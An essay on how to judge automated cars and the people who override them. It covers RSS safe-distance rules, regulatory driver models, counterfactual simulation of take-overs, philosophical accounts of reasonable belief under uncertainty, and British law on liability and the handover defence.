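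Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* at 2 m/s², *b* at 6 m/s² and *B* at 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres. These values are illustrative, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set them, and the safe distance is sensitive to them. With a response time of one second, it rises to about 36 metres. With the original response time, it rises to 27 metres if the front car might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8.

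When the gap falls below the safe distance, the situation is dangerous, and once the response time is over, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B* and the rear car can brake at *b*, which it may be unable to do on ice. They also assume that the rear car knows the distance and both speeds.

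Removing the assumption about the front car makes the rule useless. If *B* is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as though it were standing still, and traffic cannot flow normally. Choosing *B* therefore involves a judgement about acceptable risk that cannot be derived from the mathematics.

The van is stationary, so *u* is zero, and with the same values the safe distance at 100 km/h is about 83 metres. At 120 metres, RSS would let the car continue at full speed for more than a second, although a careful driver would already be slowing down. As the car brakes according to its plan, its distance from the van always exceeds the safe distance, though at one point by only 1.3 metres, so the plan complies with the rule when distance is measured to the van.

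If the distance is measured to the trailer, the car breaks the rule. The gap becomes unsafe just before the two seconds of gentle braking are over, and half a second later the car should be braking at 6 m/s² or more, but it brakes at 4.5. Whether the car broke the rule therefore depends on whether the rule is applied to the true distance or the distance the car measured. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle measurement errors in a separate part of their model, so the same crash can count as a sensing failure even though the planning succeeded.

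The swerve breaks the rule either way. Even with a half-second response time, a motorcyclist behind the woman would need about 67 metres at these speeds, and he has 15. RSS can require an evasive manoeuvre, but only when another road user has failed to respond properly, and the manoeuvre must not violate the car's duties towards anyone else.

| Yardstick | Braking, if there were no trailer | Braking, with the undetected trailer | Swerving in front of the motorcyclist |
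|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Right | Wrong | Depends on how the motorcyclist reacts |
| Careful and competent driver | Defensible | Right manoeuvre, but too gentle | Wrong |
| RSS | Right | Right by the measured distance, wrong by the true one | Wrong |
| Best option given what the car had sensed | Right | Right | Wrong |

The standards give different results mainly in the trailer case, because they use different information. The outcome standard considers everything that was there, the careful-driver standard considers what a good driver would have seen, and the best-available-option standard considers only what the car had detected. A manufacturer and an injured person could each choose a standard that favoured them without saying anything false.

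### The careful driver as a computer model

To test thousands of situations, engineers need a computer model of a careful and competent driver. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers lane-keeping systems, forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation separates preventable collisions from unpreventable ones by simulating a skilled and attentive human driver (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024, *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*). If the simulated driver would have avoided the crash, the system should have avoided it too.

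The tests cover three motorway situations: another car cuts in, the car in front brakes, or the car in front changes lanes and reveals a slower one. In one of the regulation's driver models, the driver starts to brake 0.6 seconds after a collision becomes less than two seconds away at current speeds, building up to 7.59 m/s² over roughly another 0.6 seconds. In another, the fuzzy safety model, the driver starts earlier and brakes only gently.

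The late-braking model would do badly in the woman's situation. At 100 km/h it would not react until the van was about 56 metres away, and it would hit the van at roughly 60 km/h. This is not a fair use of the model, because it was designed for a driver surprised by a sudden change. But a model of what a good driver can do in an emergency leaves out much of what makes drivers good, such as slowing down well before an emergency arises.

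The models also respond only by braking, so they cannot settle a dispute over whether a system should have braked or swerved. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, observes that braking is the most common reaction in critical situations, but argues that a reference driver should use every manoeuvre that could avoid or lessen a collision. This limitation matters more since the amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), because the regulated systems can now change lanes.

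Even with an agreed driver model, the result can depend on how a tester describes the situation. De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated real manoeuvres from drone recordings of German motorways, with starting gaps between 2 and 0.2 seconds. They then repeated the simulations with simplified manoeuvres, such as a car cutting in at constant speed. The simplification significantly changed which simulated drivers passed, and its effect varied with the type of situation, the model and the test for failure. A court told that a crash was "unpreventable" should therefore ask which driver model the test used and what the tester left out.

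### What the newest UN rules leave open

In June 2026 a UN forum approved global rules that move away from this kind of test. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) sent governments a draft regulation on automated driving systems, provisionally numbered 185. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, and it would take effect on adoption, so it cannot be in force before the end of January 2027. A parallel text exists for countries that belong to a different agreement, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has asked for public comments on it.

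According to the British consultation, the draft regulation says an automated system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but only "as a general concept". The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the draft relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, a structured argument that the system is safe (a safety case), and monitoring once vehicles are on the road.

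Negotiators have also discussed guidance on what "competent and careful" means. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they apply the concept. They could compare the system with a reference driver, check it against a list of good behaviours, or combine the two. Neither approach would be presumed better.

This flexibility makes sense for approving whole systems, which vary widely, but is less helpful for judging a single manoeuvre. One manufacturer might defend the woman's car by showing that its reference driver would also have braked late. Another that had promised its cars detect trailers would have to admit a failure.

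### The branch that nobody sees

Several of these standards have the same problem. The woman either swerves or leaves the car alone, so nobody sees both what she would achieve and what the car would do without her.

A choice can look better or worse than it was when the driver cannot see what the other choice would have led to. Suppose she swerves and the motorcyclist brakes just in time. She will believe she avoided a crash at 100 km/h, and people who hear her story will probably agree. In fact she avoided a bump at 13 km/h and nearly killed someone. If she does nothing, she will see a dented trailer and may blame herself for not swerving, because she cannot see the motorcyclist she would have hit.

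People take over when a situation looks bad, so crashes would be more common after take-overs even if every take-over helped. Comparing crash rates with and without take-overs is therefore of little help. An experimenter could remove this bias by randomly choosing who may intervene, but nobody could do that with real dangers on a public road.

Developers therefore simulate what would have happened if a human had not taken over. They take the car's recording up to the takeover, let the driving software continue from there in a simulator, and model how other road users would have responded. If the simulated car touches something, they count that as a contact the human appears to have prevented.

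Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in the United States, published an early example in 2020. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix with trained operators at the wheel and 65,000 miles with nobody there. It reports 47 contacts. Of these, 18 really happened and 29 occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if an operator had not taken over, so counting only real contacts would have missed more than half of the total.

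If the simulations were right, those 29 take-overs were justified. That total excludes take-overs where the simulated car hit nothing, and some of those must have been needless. The report covers Waymo's system at the time and trained operators who were paid to watch the road, so it does not show how often an ordinary user today would judge correctly whether to take over.

Simulation can also show how a human driver might have responded. In 2022 Waymo compared its system with a model driver who is never impaired and never looks away from the danger. In reconstructions of fatal crashes where the simulated driver had to respond to someone else's mistake, the model driver avoided 62.5% of these crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75%. The British government refers to this comparison with an "ideal human driver" in its 2026 consultation and suggests that such a driver may resemble a careful and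 competent one.

More recent research tries to make the simulated people more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which generates crashes where simulated drivers respond and brake with human-like timing. Across five broad categories and sixteen detailed types of crash, it matched the real distribution more closely than the methods its developers compared it with. This makes it useful for testing a system against a realistic mix of crashes, but it provides weaker evidence about what would have happened in a particular crash, because a simulator can get the proportions right and still get an individual case wrong.

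### What a simulated motorcyclist would do

The woman's swerve shows how much can depend on modelling other people. To keep the sums simple, we can assume that she is in the motorcyclist's path at once and brakes at 3 m/s² as she swerves, and that he brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay. With a simulated delay of half a second, he stays about 3.5 metres behind her, but with a full second he hits her car at a closing speed of about 18 km/h. The verdict on her swerve changes at a delay of about three-quarters of a second, and nobody knows how quickly this man would have reacted.

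An honest investigator would therefore simulate many possible delays and report the probability that the motorcyclist would have been hit. A result of 60%, for example, would be more informative than a single reconstruction but less satisfying to a court that wants to know who was right.

The models can also be badly wrong. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a published model of human drivers on 3,279 real lane changes. Even after training on each lane change, the model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases when it faced the same conditions again. This was a single model from several years ago, so the figure can't be used to judge the simulators developers use now. Still, the result is a good reason to ask for evidence that a simulated person behaves like a real one before using it to decide who caused a crash.

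Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a more general difficulty. A simulator that engineers have checked against reality and found accurate for one version of the driving software may not be accurate for a new one. The new version might very occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and if the simulator's designers never saw people respond to that behaviour, the simulator may not include their confusion. This could easily happen when simulating what would have followed without a take-over, since the car may have been about to do something unusual when the human stopped it.

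The developer usually holds the evidence as well. An outside expert who wants to rerun the woman's crash needs the recording, the exact version of the software and a suitable simulator. According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance under discussion at the UN would make a car's stored driving data retrievable through a publicly available standard. That data would help establish when the system was on, but establishing what it would have done next requires the software itself.

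Some respondents to the British government's 2025 call for evidence objected to relying on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, according to the Department for Transport's summary. They compared this unfavourably with how the state licenses drivers and regulates medicines. The objection seems even stronger when a developer uses its own simulator to argue that a crash was the human's fault. The Automated Vehicles Act gives British authorities powers to demand data and provides for independent investigators, who could at least ask for the simulation to be rerun with different assumptions.

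### Safer on average, and wrong this time

Suppose cars that always brake in their lane crash less often than human drivers. A manufacturer might then argue that braking was the right choice even in a case where swerving would have been better, because a policy has to be judged by all its results.

A system has to act without hindsight, applying a policy to what it detects, and even the best policy will sometimes lead to a crash. But a policy that works well on average does not make every crash excusable, just as forty years without an accident do not excuse a driver who is careless today.

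In a hypothetical set of 10,000 occasions on which a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, careful human drivers hit it 50 times. A system that always brakes in its lane hits it 20 times. A second system with the same sensors brakes and also moves over when it has confirmed that the next lane is empty, and it crashes 12 times. The system that always brakes is much safer than the human drivers, but in some of its 20 crashes it had detected that the next lane was empty and did not move over. Those choices seem wrong, and the comparison with human drivers does not show otherwise.

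In other cases, the system may have had no way to distinguish this occasion from thousands of similar ones in which swerving would have killed someone. It then seems better to call the crash unlucky than to call the choice wrong. The test is therefore whether another policy, using only the information the system had or ought to have had, would have done better across all the cases it could not tell apart. This avoids judging the system by hindsight but still allows a single choice to be wrong.

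The system that moves over may cause some crashes by misjudging a gap or startling another driver. Perhaps 3 of its 12 crashes would not have happened if it had stayed in its lane. The people hurt in those 3 can truthfully say that the older system would not have hurt them. A manufacturer that lowers its overall crash rate may therefore still have to answer for the new crashes its system causes.

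British law combines the two levels. The Automated Vehicles Act requires ministers, when writing the safety principles, to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads that are safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim concerns overall safety, so a single crash cannot show whether it has been met. The first could also apply to overall safety, but a single manoeuvre can be judged by the standard of careful and competent driving too.

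The Law Commissions had set out three possible standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Only the third depends purely on averages. If Parliament had chosen it, a manufacturer whose car drove into a trailer that almost anyone would have seen could still have claimed to meet the standard by pointing to the fleet's record.

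The government's 2026 draft sets the minimum standard as that of a careful and competent driver and describes it in terms of behaviour. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon and collision figures are available only after the vehicles are on the road.

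The shortage of data is a serious obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers in the United States at about one per million hours. An equally dangerous system would still have about a 37% chance of driving a million hours without a fatal accident, so a clean record of that length would prove little. They estimated that showing that a system is a thousand times safer would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and argued that those miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

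Developers have much more evidence about less severe crashes. The consultation cites Waymo's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. It adds that the findings concern one operator in the United States and may not carry over to other operators or to British roads. The findings are good evidence that this fleet drove more safely than ordinary drivers in the same places, but they do not show that any particular manoeuvre was right. The comparison also includes human drivers who were tired, distracted or drunk, and therefore not careful and competent.

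Average risk can also fall while the risk to one group rises. For example, a system might halve the number of car occupants killed but kill slightly more motorcyclists. Under the draft principles, self-driving vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. A system that swerved too readily could fail this test even with an excellent overall safety record.

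The government accepts that expecting no collisions would be unrealistic, but it expects the principles to help ministers decide whether a vehicle's behaviour in a particular collision met the standard and whether to impose a sanction. For the car that hit the trailer, an investigator would first ask whether careful and competent drivers would have seen the trailer in that light and at that distance. If nearly all of them would have, the car's driving fell below the standard on that occasion, even if it had stopped for many other vans.

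## How to judge the person who overrode the system or left it alone

How well a car drove is a separate question from how well the person inside it behaved, because a person can act reasonably and still be mistaken. If the woman leaves her car alone and it hits the trailer, she may have had good reason to trust it. If she instead swerves and knocks down the motorcyclist, she may have had good reason to think the car was about to crash.

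She can also be unreasonable and lucky. Elinor Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013) describes a driver who speeds through a junction in the middle of the night to get home and send an email that might save many people money. Other cars are rare there, but a crash would probably kill someone. No car is coming. Few people would say that the empty road makes the speeding all right, since the driver could not have known it was empty.

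### A drug that is certainly not the best

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson gave an example that separates what a person ought to do given the facts from what she ought to do given her evidence. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

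Suppose drug B is the cure. Jill ought to prescribe B given the facts, but A given her evidence, and most people think she should prescribe A. She knows that A is not the best drug, because either B or C must be better. But if a cure is worth 10, relief is worth 8 and death is worth −1,000, choosing between B and C at random is worth −495 on average, compared with 8 for A. A sensible person will therefore sometimes choose an option that she knows is second best.

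The woman approaching the van has a similar choice. Leaving the car alone might work perfectly or end in a crash, and so might swerving. Braking somewhat harder in her own lane is more like drug A. She will probably stop sooner than she needs to, but she avoids the worst results of the other two options. The comparison is imperfect because a lorry is close behind her and might hit her if she brakes harder.

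Some philosophers reject Jackson's conclusion. Fred Feldman, whom Mason cites, holds that the right choice is the one that would in fact turn out best. Mason disagrees, but she accepts that people use "ought" in different senses for different purposes. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug works, she may say she should have prescribed B, because she wants to do better next time. Her patient can still say she was right to prescribe A, because he wants a doctor who doesn't gamble with his life.

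Both senses are useful after a car crash. The *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) describe inspectors who will investigate incidents to reduce risk, not to establish blame. An inspector may report only that a driver did not brake until five metres before the collision, but a court deciding whether to punish her must also ask what she could have known.

### Actual belief, reasonable belief and fact

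A court could judge the person by what they actually believed, by what a reasonable person in their position would have believed, or by whether they were correct. English law uses each of these tests in some contexts.

If a man claims self-defence after hitting someone he wrongly believed was attacking him, the court judges him on the facts as he believed them to be, even if his belief was unreasonable. The force he used must still be reasonable on those facts. For careless driving, the court applies an objective standard, that of a competent and careful driver. For many minor traffic offences, it considers only whether the driver in fact broke the rule. For example, someone who drives the wrong way along a one-way street is normally guilty, however sensible her reasons for thinking that it ran both ways.

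The first two tests differ in whether it matters where a belief came from. Wodak (2017), in *Can Objectivists Account for Subjective Reasons?*, describes Anna, who has a disease that a blue pill would cure but believes that only a red pill would cure it. Under a test of actual belief, she does well to take the red pill. Under a test of reasonable belief, the judgement depends on whether she got the idea from a pharmacist or from a dream.

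The three tests give different results for people in automated cars:

| What she does | Actual belief | Reasonable belief | Correct in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ignores people shouting because she is sure the car never makes mistakes, and it runs over a casualty | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| She leaves the car to brake for the van, with no reason to think that it has missed the trailer, and it hits the trailer | Passes | Passes | Fails |
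| She brakes a little harder on an empty road, and the car would have stopped anyway | Passes | Passes | Fails, harmlessly |
| She swerves without looking because she expects a crash, the next lane happens to be empty, and the car would have crashed | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Everyone in the table passes the test of actual belief, including the woman who ignores the shouting. This test is too lenient when a person's belief endangers strangers. Under the test of correctness, two people who did nothing foolish fail and one who swerved blindly passes. That test also can't help anyone decide in advance, because someone who knew which choice would turn out to be correct would not need a test.

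Reasonable belief gives the most plausible results, but it is much vaguer than the other two. To apply it, a court needs some idea of how much weight a sensible person would give to her own alarm.

### What a feeling of alarm is worth

The earlier rule for taking over used *p*, the probability that the system would fail, without explaining where that figure might come from. In principle, it depends on three others:

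- *f* is the share of such situations that the system would mishandle.
- *h* is the chance that the human senses danger when the system would mishandle the situation.
- *a* is the chance of a false alarm, meaning that she senses danger when the system would cope.

She is alarmed and right in a share *fh* of these situations, and alarmed and wrong in a share (1 − *f*)*a*. The chance that her alarm is right is therefore

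*p* = *fh* / (*fh* + (1 − *f*)*a*).

Let *B* be the harm that a right intervention averts, which the earlier rule called *H*, and let *C* again be the harm that a needless one causes. When she is alarmed, she should intervene if

*f* · *h* · *B* > (1 − *f*) · *a* · *C*.

Here are three invented cases. In each, she senses 90% of the dangers that the system would mishandle, so *h* is 0.9.

| Case | *f* | *a* | Chance that her alarm is right | Intervene if *B* is more than |
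|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very good system, and she feels uneasy | 0.001 | 0.05 | about 2% | about 56 times *C* |
| A much worse system, and she feels uneasy | 0.1 | 0.05 | 67% | half of *C* |
| A very good system, and bystanders are shouting | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 90% | one-ninth of *C* |

In the first case, most alarms about a good system are false. In 100,000 situations, the person supervising it has 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. When bystanders are shouting, she still has 90 correct alarms but only about ten false ones, because people rarely shout at a car that is stopping properly.

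The car is equally good in the first and third cases, and she is equally perceptive. The cases differ in how often she would have the same evidence if nothing were wrong. Drivers often feel that the car is braking late even when it is coping, so even a strong feeling is weak evidence.

Even a 2% chance of danger can justify braking on an empty road, where braking needlessly may do a thousandth of the harm that braking prevents when the danger is real.

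### Numbers that nobody in the seat has

The rule assumes that harms to different people can be measured on one scale. If she swerves, she lowers the risk to herself and the people in the van by raising the risk to a motorcyclist who has no say in it. Mason notes that maximising the expected result may not always be the right response to uncertainty, for instance when the risks fall disproportionately on one person. A court might reasonably give more weight to harm to the motorcyclist than the rule does.

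The rule also assumes that *B* includes only harm that she would actually avert. If half of her justified interventions would fail, *B* is half as large, or less if the failed ones do damage. The rule covers only two options, although she could also wait. If she waits half a second at 100 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres, but in that time it may start to brake harder and remove her doubt.

A deeper difficulty is that "such situations" can be described in more than one way. Suppose her car mishandles one in 1,000 stationary vehicles, but one in ten of those towing a low trailer. Her alarm is probably false if she thinks of what is ahead as a stationary vehicle (the first row of the table), but probably right if she thinks of it as a vehicle towing a low trailer (the second row). The second description is better because it includes more of what she can see, but only someone who has studied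 the car's failures would know that the trailer matters.

She does not know *a* either. If bystanders shout at one in 1,000 cars that are coping, rather than one in 10,000, the chance that her alarm is right in the third case falls from 90% to 47%. She would need to experience many thousands of incidents to tell these rates apart. She learns little from her own interventions because she seldom finds out what the car would have done without them.

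Her position is therefore closer to that of Harry, a doctor in an example by the philosopher Holly Smith that Mason discusses. Harry has three treatments that might each cure his patient. At worst, the patient would lose the use of a foot with the first, the left hand with the second and the right hand with the third. Harry knows that losing the use of the right hand would be worst, but not how likely each loss is. A colleague who knows the probabilities tells him that the first treatment is not the best choice. Harry might still sensibly choose it, since he can't tell which of the others is better and both could do more damage. Advice to choose the treatment with the best expected result is as useless to him as "prescribe the cure" is to Jill.

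The woman can imagine the worst outcome of each option, but she doesn't know how likely those outcomes are. The rule is more useful to people with time and data, such as an engineer writing instructions for drivers or a court assessing whether an alarm was worth acting on. The woman could be expected to apply only a rough version of it. She might notice whether stopping would cause little trouble, and whether she has seen or heard something that would be very odd if the car were handling the situation.

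### Deferring to a better driver

If the car has a better record than the woman, why should her opinion count at all? The philosopher Adam Elga examined a general form of this problem in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Two people watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. If they thought beforehand that they were equally good at judging races, neither can conclude that the other is mistaken simply because he disagrees. In Elga's view, each should be as confident of being right as she would have been, before judging the race, that she would be right if they disagreed in these circumstances. When the other person is the better judge, this means giving his opinion more weight than one's own.

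Before setting off, the woman could estimate how often she would be right to worry if she became uneasy while the car drove on as normal. With a very good system, her unease would be a false alarm about 98 times in 100. If she also tends to feel certain during false alarms, feeling certain at the time should not change that estimate much.

But Elga's principle takes the circumstances into account. She could also have asked who would probably be right if people were shouting at the car to stop and it kept moving. The car's good record comes almost entirely from occasions when nobody was shouting, so it is weak evidence about this one. The best reply to the argument for deference is that a person can sensibly overrule a more reliable judge if she has evidence that the judge lacks.

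Almost everyone who overrides a system thinks they have noticed something it missed, so people can make that claim too easily. The driver needs a reason to think the car lacks her evidence, beyond the fact that she would drive differently. She has no such reason with the van, because the car has already begun to brake. The trailer is an awkward case because she has seen what the car missed but does not know that her evidence is decisive.

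The car's sensors may also detect things she cannot see. The Met Office, the British weather service, told the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission that working sensors could let an automated vehicle operate in fog too dense for a human driver. If she is alarmed because she can see nothing ahead, her alarm is weak evidence that the road is dangerous for the car.

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens considered disagreements between clinicians and diagnostic algorithms in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2020). Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons, and one may find the other has overlooked a symptom. An opaque algorithm gives no reasons a clinician can examine, so she may be unable to tell whether it has missed something or weighed the evidence better than she did. Grote and Berens also worried that clinicians would defer to algorithms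 to protect themselves from blame.

The woman in the car is worse off than the clinician, who at least sees the algorithm's answer and can often order another test. She has to work out the car's assessment from the way it brakes.

### Which reasonable person

The test of reasonable belief becomes objective only when somebody specifies the reasonable person, starting with how attentive that person is. A driver who had been watching the road would have seen the van from much further away and would never have faced a two-second decision. Mason raises a similar problem about perfectly rational people. They would never end up in the situations that real people get into, so it is unclear what it means to ask what they would do there. She prefers as the standard a person who is rational enough and good enough at estimating probabilities. A take-over human should be compared with a sensible person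 who was watching a film, with permission, until a moment ago, and a supervising human with one who was watching the road.

The reasonable person must also be assumed to know something about the system. English law has a workable approach in its definition of careless driving. The court considers the circumstances a driver could be expected to know about and any she actually knew about. If the woman is an engineer who has read test reports of her car failing to detect low trailers, the court can hold that knowledge against her, though it would not expect another driver to have read them. This gives people a small reason not to read test reports, but the alternative is to excuse someone who knew what was about to happen.

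It is harder to decide how much skill to expect. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver when her instructor sued her for his injuries. A single standard is simple, and people on the road are equally vulnerable whoever hits them. But a learner chooses to drive, while someone who takes over from an automated system may have no choice, and may have barely used the controls for months. A court could require her to steer as competently as anyone else and still accept that she knew less about what was around her.

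The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers told the Law Commissions that a user-in-charge must first realise that the car is not going to avoid the crash and only then act, so nobody should expect her to react as quickly as a driver. The extra time allowed can't be the same for someone watching the road and someone reading.

A court may judge the same conduct careful or careless depending on how it answers the questions about attention and time. The standard would still be objective, in that it would not depend on what the person believed, but two courts could apply it honestly and disagree.

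### Whether a 10% risk is enough

Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, asked the Law Commissions whether a 10% chance of an accident was enough for the user to intervene without being liable for what followed.

By the rule above, a 10% chance that the car will fail is enough only if *B* is more than nine times *C*. That is usually true when she can brake with nobody behind her, but usually not when she would have to swerve. So no single percentage can serve as a legal threshold.

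The Catapult added that the system might be better than the human at avoiding the accident. A 10% risk of a crash with the car in control should therefore be compared with the risk if she takes over. If that risk is 15%, taking over makes matters worse, even though she has correctly identified a danger.

It also asked about a car that passes very close to a hazard at high speed and is almost certain to miss it. Anyone in the seat might still be terrified. A user who grabs the wheel is wrong about the danger, but her belief may still be reasonable. Adrian Payne, an individual respondent, thought that even when a user makes things worse, someone should ask why she felt she had to intervene. This is a fair point against manufacturers, because a car that drives in a way that frightens sensible people will produce more false alarms, and its designers can do more about that than its users can.

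### The motorcyclist in the next lane

TRL, a transport research organisation, described to the Law Commissions how a well-meant intervention could cause a death. Someone on a motorway looks up, sees a collision threat ahead and steers into the next lane. She may avoid the collision, but she hits and kills a motorcyclist she did not know was there because she had not been monitoring the road.

The driver who swerved acted on two beliefs, and a court should examine them separately. She believed that the car was about to crash, and she believed, or took for granted, that the next lane was clear. The first belief may have been reasonable. She had no evidence for the second because she had not looked, so swerving was a gamble that could have prevented a crash or caused one.

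Even the first belief is demanding because, as the law firm Mills & Reeve pointed out, a person who takes evasive action needs to know that the vehicle is not about to do so itself. The firm gave the example of a driver who swerves off the road to avoid a collision that the vehicle has calculated it can avoid by braking alone.

A driver can still be reasonable to swerve without checking the next lane. If a lorry is coming towards her on the wrong side of the road, staying in her lane may be more dangerous. But if braking harder in her own lane would have worked nearly as well, she will struggle to justify steering into a space she has not looked at.

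### Judging with the ending in view

The people who judge her will know how things ended, which is why Direct Line Group warned the Law Commissions about "20:20 hindsight".

Baruch Fischhoff (1975) measured hindsight bias by having people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and telling some of them how it had ended. Those who were told an ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested the same bias in legal judgements. Some participants had to decide in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others were told that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and most of them found the city negligent.

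The car braked at 2 m/s² for two seconds and then at 4.5 m/s² for three more, which slowed it from 100 km/h to 37 km/h with about ten metres left. Braking at 5.2 m/s² from that moment would have stopped it just short of the trailer. A prosecutor could make a very persuasive case from this, saying truthfully that the driver had five seconds and needed only to touch the pedal. But she could see no reason to touch it unless she knew that the car had not detected the trailer, and she did not know that.

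Hindsight also distorts judgment in some cases more than others. If someone intervenes needlessly and the car just stops, there is no trial, so nobody judges the decision more harshly than it deserves. Courts will mostly see people who left the car alone and people who intervened but failed to prevent harm, and both will look more careless than they were.

One way to reduce hindsight bias is to show a recording that stops at the moment of decision and ask what a sensible person would have expected to happen next. This is better than showing the crash first, but it can't remove the bias completely, because everyone in a courtroom knows that something went wrong. It would also help to include recordings of similar moments that ended safely and see whether anyone can tell which one came before the crash.

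### Acting in an emergency

The common law has long made allowances for people who have to choose in a hurry. In *Jones v Boyce* (1816), a rein broke on a stagecoach, and a passenger who thought the coach was about to overturn jumped off and broke his leg. The coach did not overturn, so he would have been safe if he had stayed on it. He sued the coach's owner, and Lord Ellenborough told the jury to hold the owner liable if the owner's fault had put the passenger in a position where jumping was a reasonable precaution. The jury found for the passenger.

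In that old case, the passenger overrode the vehicle reasonably, though needlessly, and injured only himself. *Ng Chun Pui v Lee Chuen Tat* (1988), an appeal to the Privy Council from Hong Kong, is closer to the motorcyclist's case. A coach driver braked and swerved when a car cut in front of him. The coach skidded across the central reservation and hit a bus, killing a passenger. The Privy Council held that the driver had not been negligent, because he had to be judged by what was reasonable in the emergency he faced.

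The allowance generally does not cover people who created the emergency through their own carelessness. In an automated car, a supervising human who had only two seconds to decide because she was watching a film is to blame for the lack of time, but a take-over human who did the same is not, because she was allowed to look away. The emergency must also seem real to a reasonable person, so the allowance does not cover someone who panics at ordinary braking.

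The allowance excuses the person without compensating the victim. If the woman swerves reasonably in an emergency and is not negligent, the motorcyclist may have no claim against her and would have to seek compensation from someone else.

### Who answers for a failed rescue

In 2018 the Law Commissions asked whether a vehicle should still count as driving itself when a user tries and fails to avert a crash that the system is causing. Of the 130 people and organisations that answered, 52 (40%) agreed that the system should bear responsibility, 44 (34%) disagreed and 34 (26%) gave another answer.

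The law firm Stewarts agreed because it wanted victims to receive compensation without arguments about whether the user could have prevented the accident. The trade association techUK agreed because it did not want the law to encourage people to take over and then punish them for their mistakes.

On the other side, the Crown Prosecution Service called it artificial to say that someone holding the controls was not driving. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders thought it unfair to blame a manufacturer when a misguided intervention made a collision worse. The Floow, which analyses driving data, feared that the rule would encourage people to take control and might help fraudsters who stage crashes for insurance money.

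Much of the disagreement was over which of the three tests to use. BMW would have spared the user only if the system's failings had "demonstrably required" her to interfere, which is close to testing whether she was in fact correct. TRL would have spared her if she had reasonable grounds to think a collision was imminent. The Faculty of Advocates suggested a presumption that the vehicle was still driving itself, with exceptions for users who wrongly took control and drove negligently or recklessly.

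The question also combined compensation with blame. An insurer can pay the motorcyclist without anyone deciding that the woman did wrong, and Stewarts' argument is a strong reason to make that easy. But it is no reason to excuse her from a criminal charge if she was drunk when she took the wheel, an example another respondent raised. AXA proposed a middle position for civil claims, in which the user could bear part of the responsibility if her intervention was necessary but made matters worse, and all of it if the system had not caused the accident.

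### The handover defence

Britain's immunity rule exposes a user-in-charge to more legal risk for wrongly taking over than for wrongly leaving the car alone. She is immune from driving offences if she leaves it alone, but if she takes over she becomes a driver, with a driver's duties, in whatever situation the car is already in. Without some protection, her safest legal course would be not to intervene.

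The Law Commissions illustrated the problem in 2020 with a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street. The user takes over but cannot avoid a collision. Even if she could avoid one, she would commit an offence by driving the wrong way from the moment she took control. The Commissions proposed a defence for cases where, given what the system had done, "a competent and careful driver could not have avoided the offence".

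Of the 71 people and organisations that responded, 54 agreed and three disagreed, but several thought the test too strict. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, argued that competent drivers vary in skill and that each drives better at some times than at others. A user who drove acceptably might therefore have no defence if the best competent driver could have avoided the offence. Connected Places Catapult and the CertiCAV project described someone who looks up from another activity, sees an immediate risk of collision and does her best. She may still respond less well than a driver who was already concentrating, and punishing her is unlikely to deter anyone.

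These arguments persuaded the Law Commissions. In their 2022 report they widened the defence to cover anyone who drove as well as a court could reasonably expect a competent and careful driver to drive in that situation. Parliament adopted much the same test in section 47(3) of the Automated Vehicles Act, which is in *Criminal liability for vehicle use*. The immunity continues after the user takes over if two conditions hold:

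1. The act that would be an offence results from something the vehicle did while she was its user-in-charge.
2. It does not also result from her own driving, after she took over, falling below the standard that one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

The test is whether the user acted reasonably, so she can pass it even if she fails to prevent harm. In the one-way street example, the driver is protected if she brakes promptly but still hits an oncoming car. She is also protected while she looks for a safe way to turn round, but probably not if she drives on to the far end because it is quicker.

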